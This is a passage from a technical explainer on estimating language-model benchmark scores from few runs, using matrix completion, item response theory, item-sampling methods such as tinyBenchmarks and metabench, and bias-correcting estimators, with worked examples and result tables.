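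They also adapted Ruan's component method. Its median error was 5.9 points when they built the components from the eight best-covered benchmarks, and 12.2 points when they used the whole matrix with its gaps filled in. Ruan designed the method for tables with under 5% of their cells missing, but this matrix is missing more than three quarters of its cells.

The hide-half test is easier than the developer's problem. The average model in the matrix has 31 known scores, so BenchPress typically had about fifteen to work from, three times as many as she has. The source models also include some released after the target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran a separate test for new releases, covered later.

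The result holds up on other data. The median error was 4.4 points on an updated matrix from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. It was 2.9 points on both a matrix from the HELM leaderboard and one from the *Every Eval Ever* database. Guessing each benchmark's median score would miss by 4.1 points on the HELM matrix and 7.0 on the *Every Eval Ever* matrix, so BenchPress removed about 30% of the error on HELM and almost 60% on *Every Eval Ever*.

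### Which benchmarks should the developer run?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the most informative probes with a *greedy* procedure. They tried every benchmark as the only probe, kept the one that gave the lowest error across all models, then tried every remaining benchmark as the second, and so on. The best five were:

- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields
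- the Codeforces programming rating
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles

With these five, the median error over each model's known scores was 3.93 points. When the search was restricted to 25 cheap benchmarks, it selected GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the code-editing test Aider Polyglot, and two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2026. The error rose to 4.55 points. Checking all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks reduced it only to 4.47, so the greedy search loses little accuracy.

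Both headline figures are too optimistic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the same matrix to choose the probes and to score them. At each step the procedure picks the best of more than a hundred candidates, and part of that candidate's advantage is luck that won't carry over to other models. They say that the figures are not estimates for new models and that anyone with a different matrix should repeat the search. A stricter test would choose the probes using some of the models and measure the error on the others, as Smola does.

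As in the test on new releases, the median counts the probes as errors of zero. For a model with 31 known scores, five probes are 16% of the total, so the median of the whole set is only about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores that BenchPress predicted. This helps explain why five probes seem to do better than the fifteen or so visible scores in the hide-half test. The probe test also hides scores from one model at a time, so more of the other models' scores are available.

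The kinds of probes the search selects will probably hold up better than the exact list. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro appear in all four of the ten-benchmark sets that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, and most of the other choices test reasoning, mathematics or code. The lists sometimes include two versions of nearly the same test, such as AIME 2025 and AIME 2026. The second version measures nearly the same hidden factors as the first, but averaging the two reduces the noise in a 30-problem contest, where each problem is worth 3.3 points.

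The five cheap probes contain about 13,200 questions, 12,032 of them from MMLU-Pro. The developer needs to run only a random 1,000 of the MMLU-Pro questions. That would estimate her model's MMLU-Pro score with a standard error of about 1.5 points or less, which is small compared with the error of the predictions made from that score.

### Does it put models in the right order?

A customer may care less about the exact score than about which of two models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used the hide-half test to compare pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one of the two scores hidden. The completed table ordered 92.1% of pairs correctly when the true scores were at least five points apart, 88.0% when they were at least two points apart, and 83.8% across all pairs without an exact tie.

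The first and last of these figures allow a rough estimate of how BenchPress does on close pairs. About 136,000 of the 590,000 pairs were less than five points apart. If the percentages applied to all the pairs pooled together, BenchPress would have ordered only about 56% of those close pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. The 92% also includes many easy pairs of an old model and a new one. The current leading models are usually only a few points apart, where the predicted order is least reliable.

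Shortlists based on predicted scores also miss some of the top models. When BenchPress filled in the hidden scores and picked the top 10% of models on a benchmark, it found 72% of the true top 10%. For the top 30%, it found 84%.

With one probe, GPQA Diamond, as the only known score for each target, the completed table correctly ordered 78.9% of model pairs at least five points apart. Ten probes chosen specifically for ranking raised this to 88.9%, or 86.2% with cheap benchmarks only. The caveat about choosing probes on the same data applies here too.

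### How far can she trust one prediction?

A median error of 4.6 points doesn't identify which predictions are bad, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate the likely error of each one. The network uses two kinds of evidence. The first is how much the predictions for a cell differ when it is filled by about a dozen other methods and by BenchPress with slightly different settings. If they differ widely, the prediction is more likely to be far off. The second is how many scores the model and the benchmark already have, and how closely the most similar model and benchmark track them.

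The network learns from hidden cells in other parts of the data, so it never sees the score whose error it is estimating. Sorting the predictions by this reliability score works well:

| Predictions kept | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 |
| All | 4.6 |

The developer could accept the predictions in the top rows and run the benchmarks for the rest. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that benchmarks with a narrow range of scores are easier to predict, and the range is one of the network's inputs. So for some of the most trusted cells, guessing the benchmark's average would probably be almost as accurate.

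They also used the reliability score to compute a margin of error. They divided each past error by its estimated risk, found the value that 90% of these ratios stay below, and multiplied it by the new cell's risk. The resulting interval should contain the true score 90% of the time. The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, and the 95% intervals about 35.

The 50-item random sample in the earlier table had almost the same median error as BenchPress, but the sample's 90% interval is about 23 points wide and its 95% interval about 27. BenchPress makes more very large errors. This matters if she plans to publish forty predicted scores, since about four of them could fall outside their 90% intervals.

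Accuracy also depends heavily on how many models have known scores on the benchmark being predicted. In a separate experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid most of a benchmark's scores and varied how many remained. With five known scores, the 80% interval was 32 points wide and the median error was 5.8 points. With twenty, the width fell to 23 points and the error to 4.7. A benchmark released last month, with scores for only a handful of models, is therefore hard to predict accurately, however many other scores the developer has.

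In the 2024 work on Collaborative Performance Prediction, the typical (root-mean-square) error on BIG-Bench Hard was about 27 points when no scores for that benchmark were available. Adding two models' scores reduced the error to 9 points. For HumanEval, a programming test, two scores reduced it only from 35 points to 28.

### Could a language model make the prediction?

Language models are trained on text about other language models, so one could ask one of them to predict the missing score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For each hidden score, the prompt listed the target model's known scores and five similar models, with their scores on the shared benchmarks and on the one where the target's score was hidden. One version of the prompt used the real names of the models and benchmarks, and the other replaced them with labels such as "Benchmark A".

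| Predictor | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, real names | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5, names hidden | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | 4.63 |

With the names hidden, GPT-5.5 does about as well as BenchPress. With the names visible, it does better by more than a point. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute the advantage to the model's memory of public reputations and possibly of the leaderboards themselves. That seems right, since the scores it had to predict were all public and GPT-5.5 may have seen some of them in training. But recalling a score isn't predicting it, and the developer's unreleased model has no public scores to recall.

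However, names can also help legitimately. Somebody who knows that one benchmark is a mathematics contest and another tests web search can guess better than somebody who sees only "Benchmark A" and "Benchmark B", and that knowledge would still help with a new model. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but testing GPT-5.5 only on scores that first appeared after its training data ended would. Until then, 3.50 is best read as an upper limit on how much names could help, and the hidden-name result as what can be predicted from the scores alone.

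BenchPress is also much more convenient because it fits the matrix once to fill every cell, while GPT-5.5 has to generate a paid answer for the cells being predicted.

### A network trained on artificial tables

BenchPress learns its hidden numbers anew from each matrix, whereas MatrixFormer, which dates from October 2026, fills in a new table without any fitting. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained it only on artificial tables. They generated random tables with different numbers of factors and different patterns of gaps, then trained the network to recover the missing values. MatrixFormer is a *transformer*, the kind of neural network that language models use. It updates each cell using the other cells in its row, then the other cells in its column, and repeats this eight times. For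 each empty cell, it outputs a probability distribution, and the mean of that distribution is the prediction.

The same network can fill in film ratings, medical tables and economic data, and Saha and colleagues also tried it on language-model scores. They used four matrices that Smola had released, hid a tenth of the models at a time, revealed each hidden model's scores on up to fifteen chosen benchmarks, and predicted the rest. They compared the results with Smola's own correlation-based predictor:

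*z*(missing) = *R*(missing, known) · [ *R*(known, known) + 0.01·*I* ]⁻¹ · *z*(known)

Each *z* is a list of standardised scores, *R* holds the correlations between benchmarks, and *I* is the identity matrix, a small multiple of which keeps the calculation stable. If the model's only known score is 1 standard deviation above average, and that probe's correlation with the missing benchmark is 0.8, the prediction is 0.8/1.01, or 0.79 standard deviations above average. With several probes, the inverse matrix avoids double-counting similar ones.

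The errors below are root-mean-square errors in standard deviations, after revealing fifteen benchmarks.

| Matrix | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Smola's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine leaderboards merged | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Early BenchPress matrix (February 2026) | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| MTEB (text-embedding tests) | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
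| MMLU by subject | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.29 | 0.27 |

MatrixFormer predicts more accurately on the two sparse matrices, and Smola's formula is as good or slightly better on the two dense ones. This is probably because the formula relies on correlations between benchmarks, which are less reliable when few models have scores on both. The merged matrix has 6,441 pairs of benchmarks, and if its missing scores were randomly distributed, a typical pair would share only about eleven models. On the MMLU matrix, every correlation comes from thousands of models. Some of the difference on the merged matrix also comes from one of the ten rounds, in which a single extreme score made Smola's predictor less accurate. Without that round, the errors are 0.60 and 0.64.

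The second row is the closest to the developer's problem. On the early BenchPress matrix, Smola's predictor did about as badly as guessing each benchmark's average, and MatrixFormer reduced the error by only about a quarter. This measure is much harsher than the median errors that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, because it squares each error and so gives the largest misses the most weight. Choosing fifteen benchmarks also often revealed far fewer than fifteen scores, because many of the cells were already empty.

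Saha and colleagues did not run BenchPress's predictor on these matrices, so nobody has yet compared the two newest methods directly. The code for both is public, so the developer could compare them on her own matrix by hiding some of the scores she already has.

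## How do a few questions stand in for a whole benchmark?

Matrix completion estimates the score of a developer's model on a benchmark without running it. On a long benchmark such as MMLU, she can get firmer evidence by running a small share of the items, but those 50 or 100 items may be easier or harder than the rest. The source models' item-level records help correct for this because they show how hard each item is and which items models tend to get right or wrong together.

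### Ability and difficulty

Exam boards have a similar problem when students sit different versions of a test. Item response theory (IRT) solves it by putting abilities and difficulties on one scale. In its simplest form, the *Rasch* or one-parameter model, a model with ability *θ* answers an item of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*)))

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

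The two-parameter model is the earlier formula for the log odds, written as a probability. It includes the sensitivity *α*, which testers call *discrimination*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

An item's sensitivity, *α*, measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. If *α* is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If *α* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence that the model is strong.

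The difficulties and sensitivities are estimated from the source models, which have each answered every item. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and sensitivities that make the resulting table of right and wrong answers most likely. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would not change that likelihood, so the program must also fix the zero point, usually at the average ability. It then keeps the difficulties and sensitivities fixed and estimates only the target model's ability, which is why a few answers can be enough for a useful estimate.

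### One ability by hand

Suppose the developer runs four items with difficulties −1, 0, 0 and 1, and her LLM gets three right. Under the Rasch model, the LLM's most likely ability is the one at which it would be expected to get three right. An ability of 1 gives 2.84 expected right answers, and 1.5 gives 3.18. At 1.2, the probabilities of getting each item right are 0.90, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.55, which add up to 2.99, so the ability is about 1.2.

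It makes no difference which three items the LLM got right, though it would in the two-parameter model, where each right answer counts in proportion to the item's sensitivity.

Now she can predict the 100 items that she didn't run:

| Difficulty | Unseen items | Chance of a right answer | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 90% | 18.0 |
| 0 | 30 | 77% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 30 | 55% | 16.5 |
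| 2 | 20 | 31% | 6.2 |

The model is expected to answer 63.8 of the other 100 questions correctly. Adding the three it already got right gives about 67 out of 104, or 64%. Its raw average on the four questions she ran was 75%, which is too high because those questions were easier than the rest of the benchmark.

Four answers are still far too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of the ability is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of *P*(1 − *P*) over the items run, which here is 1.2. An ability of 0 would mean a score of 41%, and 2.4 would mean 83%. If the model had got all four items right, the most likely ability would be infinite, because a higher ability always makes four right answers more likely. Programs avoid this by adding a *prior*, an assumption that the target is probably not very different from the source models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities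 Across Benchmarks* takes the prior's centre and spread from the source models' abilities.

### Which items are worth running?

The quantity added up in that standard error is called *Fisher information*. For one item in the two-parameter model, it is

*α*² · *P*(1 − *P*)

An item carries the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. For a model with an ability of 1.2, an item of difficulty 1 carries almost three times as much information as an item of difficulty −1, which the model would nearly always get right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) plots this for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, halfway through a simulated training run. The most informative items have a difficulty close to the model's ability at that point. *Adaptive* testing uses this by choosing each new item based on the answers so far, as some computerised school tests do.

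Informative items are a poor sample of the benchmark. If the developer gives every model items that it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, every model will score about 50%. The raw average then can't distinguish between models, and the estimate depends entirely on how the IRT model converts ability to a benchmark score. If the estimated item difficulties are wrong, running more items will not correct the estimate. The developer can instead choose items that represent the whole benchmark.

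### Anchor Points, 2023

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, chose representative items without IRT. They recorded the probability each model gave to the correct answer on six language-classification benchmarks, including SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. For many pairs of items, these probabilities rise and fall together across models, so running both gives little more information than running one.

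The anchor point method groups items that are strongly correlated across the source models and picks the most central item in each group as its *anchor point*. A target model's score is the average probability it gives to the right answers on the anchor points, weighted by the size of each group. In an example from SST-2, three anchor points represented 47%, 48% and 5% of the 872 items. Comparing two randomly chosen models on these three items identified the better one 84% of the time, versus 67% for three random items.

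In the main experiment, Vivek and colleagues drew 10 of 87 model-prompt combinations at random as sources and ranked the other 77. Averaged over test sizes from 1 to 30 items, agreement with the true ranking was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random items, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Anchor points can be unreliable when they are chosen using so few source models. In a smaller test on six MMLU subjects, with seven source and seven target models, anchor points did better than random items on average (0.45 against 0.38) but much worse on Global Facts, a set of obscure statistics (0.15 against 0.25). Vivek and colleagues suspect that the correlations learned from seven models were weak or accidental there. Random items also caught up with anchor points before 100 items in 19 of the 30 settings they tried. The weighted score can only be used to rank models, not to estimate their accuracy.

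### tinyBenchmarks and metabench, 2024

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) combined representative items with IRT in *tinyBenchmarks*. They had records for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and used three quarters of them, about 296, as source models. Their IRT model allows several abilities, so each item has a difficulty and a sensitivity to each ability. They grouped items with similar difficulties and sensitivities, ran the item nearest the centre of each group, and weighted its result by the group's size.

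They also tried grouping items directly by which source models got them right. This worked well on ordinary models but less well on 40 models that developers had specialised for fields such as code, biology or finance. Results for the IRT groups changed only slightly.

They then used one of two estimators. *P-IRT* (performance IRT) adds the target's actual right answers to its predicted chances on all the other items, as in the worked example. Its random error is small, but if the IRT model describes the items badly, the estimate is biased and more data will not remove the bias. *GP-IRT* (generalised P-IRT) mixes this estimate with the plain weighted average of the items run:

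*λ* · (weighted average) + (1 − *λ*) · (P-IRT estimate), where *λ* = *b*² / (*σ*²/*n* + *b*²)

Here *n* is the number of items run, *σ*² is the variance of a model's results from item to item, and *b* is the typical error of the IRT predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues measured *b* by fitting the IRT model on some of the source models and predicting the others. If *σ*² is 0.24 and *b* is 3 points, the target's own average gets a weight of 27% with 100 random items and 79% with 1,000. (For anchor items they divide *σ*² by four, because well-chosen items have less random error.)

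Using 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, this method estimated the full score with an average error of 1.9 points for models newer than the source models. By the random-sampling formula, matching that accuracy would take about 420 random items for a model that answers 60% of questions correctly. In a separate test with randomly chosen target models, the error exceeded 4 points for one of 99 models, a very weak one. All the models in these tests were open models from before February 2024, and the later comparison of eleven methods gave less encouraging results for models stronger than the sources. Maia Polo and colleagues warned about rapid gains in capability and recommended refreshing the items regularly.

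Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, used many more source models. They collected over 152 million answers from the same leaderboard, with complete results on all six of its benchmarks for 5,055 models, and held out a tenth of the models for the final test. They first searched 10,000 random 350-item subsets of each benchmark for good ones. They then fitted a two-parameter model with a single ability per benchmark, and kept items that together give information about models at every level of ability. This cut 28,632 items to 858, an average of 143 per benchmark. The root-mean-square error was 1.24 points for a single benchmark and 0.58 points for the average of all six.

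Kipnis and colleagues doubt that tinyBenchmarks had enough data, since it fitted up to 15 abilities with only 395 models and had far more parameters than observations. The claim about parameters is true if each model counts as one observation. But each item had at most 16 parameters, fitted to about 296 right-or-wrong answers, which is not much data but may be enough.

The reported figures probably make the task look too easy. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* points out that most of the leaderboard's thousands of models are adaptations of a small set of base models, so a random tenth of them will include many with close relatives among the source models. The developer could expect an error of 1.24 points for another variant of a familiar model, but that figure is much weaker evidence of the error for a new architecture.

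### Item-level collaborative filtering

Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*, used a two-stage method to predict a model's results on individual items the way a film site predicts a user's ratings, without estimating model ability or item difficulty.

The first stage chooses the items, starting with the ones on which the source models disagree most, since an item that half of them get right separates models best. It runs the target on these items, finds the source models with the most similar results, and adds items that separate the target from those models. It repeats this until the budget runs out, so each target gets its own set of items.

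The second stage predicts the items that the target didn't run:

- If nearly all source models get an item right, or nearly all get it wrong, the prediction is their average result.
- If the item closely resembles some that the target has run, the prediction is the target's average on the three most similar.
- Otherwise, the prediction is the average result of the most similar source models.

To have more to compare with, the method also borrows the target's results on related subjects and converts them into artificial items.

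Zhong and colleagues tested this on the 395 models from the tinyBenchmarks work, using the oldest three quarters as sources. Their method predicted the score on each subject more accurately than random sampling, tinyBenchmarks and two other methods. But it used 10% to 50% of the items, with at least 20 per subject. On MMLU's 57 subjects that is well over 1,000 items, ten times as many as tinyBenchmarks used. A customer who only wants the overall score doesn't need that many.

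They also tested whether the text of a question could replace the source models' records. With 21 source models and 11 newer targets, the average error was 3.5 points when items were grouped by past results and 21 points when they were grouped by meaning. Vivek and colleagues had noticed something similar on MMLU, where high-school and college physics questions share much of their vocabulary, but models that do well on one set don't do especially well on the other.

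### Several abilities and the price of an item

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* uses IRT to predict an LLM's results on many tasks, including tasks it hasn't run at all. The IRT model has one general ability that affects every item and several narrower ones. In each of 20 trials, the paper estimated the item parameters from 55 LLMs and predicted the results of 10 others. It adaptively chose the items expected to most reduce the uncertainty of the predictions on the other tasks.

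With 16 items in total, the average error over 112 held-out tasks was below 7 points. For a model that is right 60% of the time, random sampling would need about 31 items per task, or roughly 3,500 in total, to match that. Adding more items helped much less, and 128 items reduced the error only to just under 6 points. Predictions based on several abilities were also more accurate than predictions based on one.

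The paper counts tokens as well as items, because a hard puzzle about a faulty table costs 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as an MMLU question about world religions. Dividing each item's information by its expected token count reduced the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, whose long working makes token counts larger and harder to predict.

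### Reusing cached responses

Leaderboards often keep the text of each model's answers as well as the marks. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, predict a score from how similar the target's answers are to those of source models. Their method works like this:

1. Run a few items on the target model.
2. Turn every model's answer to each of these items into a list of numbers. For free text, another AI model produces numbers that represent the meaning. For multiple choice, the numbers record which option the model chose.
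3. Measure how far apart each pair of models is over all the items.
4. Place the models on a map with eight dimensions that preserves these distances as well as possible.
5. Fit a regression that predicts the source models' full scores from their positions on the map, and apply it to the target's position.

The method never checks whether the target's answers are right, so it is attractive when grading is expensive, for example when human experts have to do it.

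The test used up to 95 models from 20 families on four tasks from the HELM leaderboard. To predict one model's scores, Helm and colleagues removed its whole family from the sources, so predictions for a Llama model, for example, used no other Llama models. This *leave-one-family-out* test is much stricter than a random split. The table gives average errors in points. The IRT column shows results for a Rasch model with the same random items, and the last column shows results for a blend of cached responses, IRT and the target's own average.

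| Task | Items run | Source models' average | Random sample | IRT | Cached responses | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law) | 16 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| | 64 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 16 | 13.1 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| | 64 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MATH | 16 | 23.4 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| | 64 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 4.2 |
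| WMT-14 (translation) | 16 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| | 64 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

On law, medicine and mathematics, IRT's errors were 16 to 21% smaller than the random sample's, about the same reduction as running 40 to 60% more random items. This gain is much smaller than the one tinyBenchmarks reported, probably because the items here were chosen at random and the source models included none of the target's relatives.

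On translation, IRT was far worse than guessing the source models' average, and going from 16 to 64 items hardly helped, which suggests that IRT is the wrong model for the task. The likely cause is that WMT-14 scores each translation between 0 and 1 by how closely it matches a human translation, while IRT needs answers that are simply right or wrong.

Cached responses have the opposite weakness. With 64 MATH items, their estimates were almost twice as far off as the target's own average. This may be because two long solutions can look almost the same but end in different numbers. The blend didn't solve the problem, because it weights the target's own average by the share of the benchmark that the target has run, which is only 15% for 64 of the 437 MATH items. The tinyBenchmarks formula for *λ* would give that average more than half the weight, because it accounts for the size of the other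 estimate's errors.

Helm and colleagues prove that their approach beats a partial sample given enough source models, but they assume that every possible target model is close to some source model. With only 20 randomly chosen source models, accuracy varied widely, and the worst errors exceeded 40 points on LegalBench and MATH.

### How many source models?

Papers emphasize the number of items run on the target, but all of these methods also rely on answers that source models have already given. Those answers would be expensive if the developer had to produce them herself.

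| Work | Source models | Items answered by each | Source answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivek and colleagues | 10 | up to 6,000 per benchmark | up to 60,000 per benchmark |
| Maia Polo and colleagues, MMLU | about 296 | 14,000 | 4.1 million |
| Kipnis and colleagues | about 5,000 | 28,632 | over 150 million |
| Zhong and colleagues, MMLU | about 296 | 14,000 | 4.1 million |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | 55 | 109,564 | 6 million |
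| Helm and colleagues, four tasks | 82 to 94 | about 4,200 | about 0.4 million |

More source models make the estimates of item difficulty more precise. At best, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is 2/√*N*, where *N* is the number of source models. That is 0.63 with 10 models, 0.27 with 55 and 0.12 with 296. An error of 0.63 can make an item with a 50% chance of a correct answer look like one with a 65% chance. Some of these errors cancel out over thousands of items, but the program also uses these noisy estimates to decide which items to run.

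Choosing the right source models may matter more than having many of them. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used the records of more than 4,000 models to weight each benchmark item, so that the weighted score would rank models by how helpful or honest their answers are, as judged by other AI models trained on ratings by people or by GPT-4. With naive selection, they needed around 1,000 source models and 5,000 items, but as few as 20 models could be enough. However, they found those 20 with knowledge of the answers, and nobody has shown how to pick them in advance.

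The same work shows that a small test that reproduces a benchmark's score is no better a guide to helpfulness than the benchmark itself. When the leaderboard's full set of items was used to rank pairs of large models (70 billion parameters or more) by helpfulness, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The tinyBenchmarks items were also right 54% of the time, and the metabench items 56%.

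### IRT as matrix completion

Bergner, Halpin and Vie (2023), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering*, show that the usual IRT models are special cases of a single formula. The logarithm of the odds that a model answers an item correctly is

(model offset) + (item offset) + *θ*₁·*x*₁ + *θ*₂·*x*₂ + …

where the *θ*s belong to the model and the *x*s to the item. With no products, this is the Rasch model. With one product and no model offset, it is the two-parameter model, and with more products it is IRT with several abilities. It is also nearly the formula that BenchPress uses for whole benchmarks, except that IRT has to fit right and wrong answers instead of known scores. Bergner and colleagues even choose the number of products by hiding some answers and predicting them, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos did with benchmark scores.

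If an IRT model is valid, the table of log odds has a very low rank. For 296 source models and 14,000 items, the two-parameter IRT model computes all 4.1 million cells from 296 abilities and 28,000 item parameters, two for each item.

The converse is false, as Fisch and colleagues noted. Here are the log odds for two models with opposite strengths:

| Model | Maths item | Writing item |
|---|---|---|
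| A | +1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1 |

This table has rank 1, because each row is the other multiplied by −1. But if A has the higher ability, the writing item must have negative sensitivity, meaning that abler models do worse on it. If B has the higher ability, the same is true of the maths item. This can't happen in a proper test with one ability, where a stronger model should have at least as good a chance on every item. Matrix completion has no such restriction and would fit the table perfectly, but it needs enough data to rule out patterns that IRT excludes from the start.

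### Where the assumptions fail

IRT in its usual form treats each answer as right or wrong, so it doesn't suit translation, summaries or other tasks with partial credit. Maia Polo and colleagues get around this by counting marks above a threshold as right, with the threshold set so that the total over all source models stays about the same. The prediction for a single model can still be far off. If the threshold is 0.4, a model that gets 0.3 on every translation has no right answers, so IRT would predict a score near zero when the true score is 30%. Multiple-choice tests raise a smaller problem. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25%, but the Rasch formula gives a very weak model a chance close to zero. Testers often add a third parameter for guessing, which again takes more source answers to estimate.

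Describing each model by a single ability implies that all models find the same items hard. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, which could happen after a big change in architecture or training data. Some items also depart from this pattern for ordinary models. One SST-2 sentence, officially labeled positive, describes sympathy for two film characters that may really be pity. The more confident prompted models were in the correct labels of other items, the less confident they tended to be in the official label of this one. Giving each model more abilities can handle such cases, but each added ability means estimating another number for every item.

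The formulas assume that a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is known. This fails when several questions share a passage, because one misreading can lead to wrong answers on all of them. It also fails when a model has seen part of a benchmark in training. Bergner and colleagues explain that adding enough abilities would restore independence in principle, because a shared passage acts like an extra ability that matters for only a few items. However, no realistic set of source models would be large enough to estimate that many abilities.

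When items depend on one another, the estimate may still be close, but its margin of error is too narrow. If 100 items come in 20 groups of five, and a model gets either all or none of each group right, the developer has only 20 independent results. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the standard error of the plain average is then 11 points, but the formula that assumes independent items gives 4.9.

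## Can other models' records be used without biasing the estimate?

The within-benchmark methods above use source models' records to predict results on the items that the developer didn't run. If those predictions are too high on average, her estimate will be too, and running a few more items hardly helps. A statistical correction removes this bias however bad the predictor is. It needs no extra runs, but it saves less work than the most optimistic results in the last part suggest.

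### Filling the gaps directly

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the developer runs 50 of them, chosen at random. Her model gets 31 right, or 62%. She predicts its score on each item using the share of source models that got the item right. These predictions average 70% over the whole benchmark and 72% over the 50 items she ran.

The simplest estimate combines her 50 real results with predictions for the other 950 items, which gives 69.5%. That is almost entirely the source models' score. If they really are 10 points better than her model, this estimate will be 9.5 points too high on average, and running another 50 items would only reduce the error to 9 points. If she treats all 1,000 entries as real results, she will get a standard error of about 1.5 points, which doesn't account for this bias.

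Fisch and colleagues call this approach naive imputation and tested it with predictions from matrix completion. The method's confidence intervals contained the true score less often than they should, and its squared error was sometimes larger than that of the plain average of the items run.

### The correction

The developer can measure the predictor's error on the 50 items where she has both a prediction and a real result. Her model scored 62% on those items and the predictions averaged 72%, which is 10 points too high. The average prediction for the whole benchmark is 70%, so she subtracts 10 points and gets 60%.

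In symbols, let *y* be the real result on an item (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and *ŷ* the prediction. With *N* items in the benchmark and *n* of them run, the estimate is

(average *ŷ* over all *N* items) + (average of *y* − *ŷ* over the *n* items run)

This estimate is unbiased because the items run are a random sample. Over many possible samples, the average gap between real results and predictions on those items equals the average gap on the whole benchmark. Adding that gap to the average prediction cancels the predictions and leaves the average real result. If a predictor gave every item a 100% chance, the gap would be 62 − 100 = −38 points, and the estimate would be 100 − 38 = 62%, the same as the plain average.

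The same estimate can also be written as

(average *y* over the items run) − [ (average *ŷ* over the items run) − (average *ŷ* over all items) ]

The part in square brackets measures how much easier or harder the drawn items are than the whole benchmark, according to the predictions. Here the predicted score is 72% on the 50 items and 70% on the whole benchmark, so the developer takes 2 points off her model's 62%. If the predictions were 10 points too high on every item, the correction would be the same, because it depends only on how the predictions differ from item to item.

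### How much it helps

The correction removes bad luck only to the extent that the predictions track the model's real results, as measured by the correlation *ρ* between the two across items.

It also helps to multiply the square brackets by a number *λ* before subtracting them. The brackets average zero over many samples, so any fixed *λ* leaves the estimate unbiased. The best choice is the covariance of *y* and *ŷ* divided by the variance of *ŷ*, which shrinks the adjustment when the predictions are poor. With that choice, the variance of the estimate is

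[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ] · [ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)·*ρ*² ]

The first factor is the variance of the random-sample baseline. If the model is right 60% of the time, *n* is 50, *N* is 1,000 and *ρ* is 0.6, the second factor is 1 − 0.95 × 0.36, or 0.66. This cuts the variance by about a third and the standard error from 6.9 to 5.6 percentage points. Random sampling alone would take 76 items to reach the same precision. The table shows other correlations for the same case.

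| Correlation | Standard error (points) | Random items needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 76 |
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 128 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 217 |

High correlations are hard to reach because luck strongly affects single right-or-wrong results. If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the items and a 30% chance on the other half, predictions equal to those chances would correlate at only 0.61 with the actual results.

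A poorly chosen *λ* can make the estimate less precise than using no predictions at all. Suppose the developer's prediction is one source model's right and wrong answers, that this model also scores 60%, and that the two models agree on 71% of the items. The correlation is then 0.4. With *λ* set to 1, the standard error would rise to 7.6 points. With the best *λ*, 0.4, it would fall to 6.4.

### Two routes to the same estimator

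Statisticians reached this formula from different starting points. *Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW) grew out of work in the 1990s on studies with missing data, such as a medical trial in which only some patients have a final measurement. It estimates the average as

(1/*N*) · Σ [ *ŷ* + (*r*/*π*)·(*y* − *ŷ*) ]

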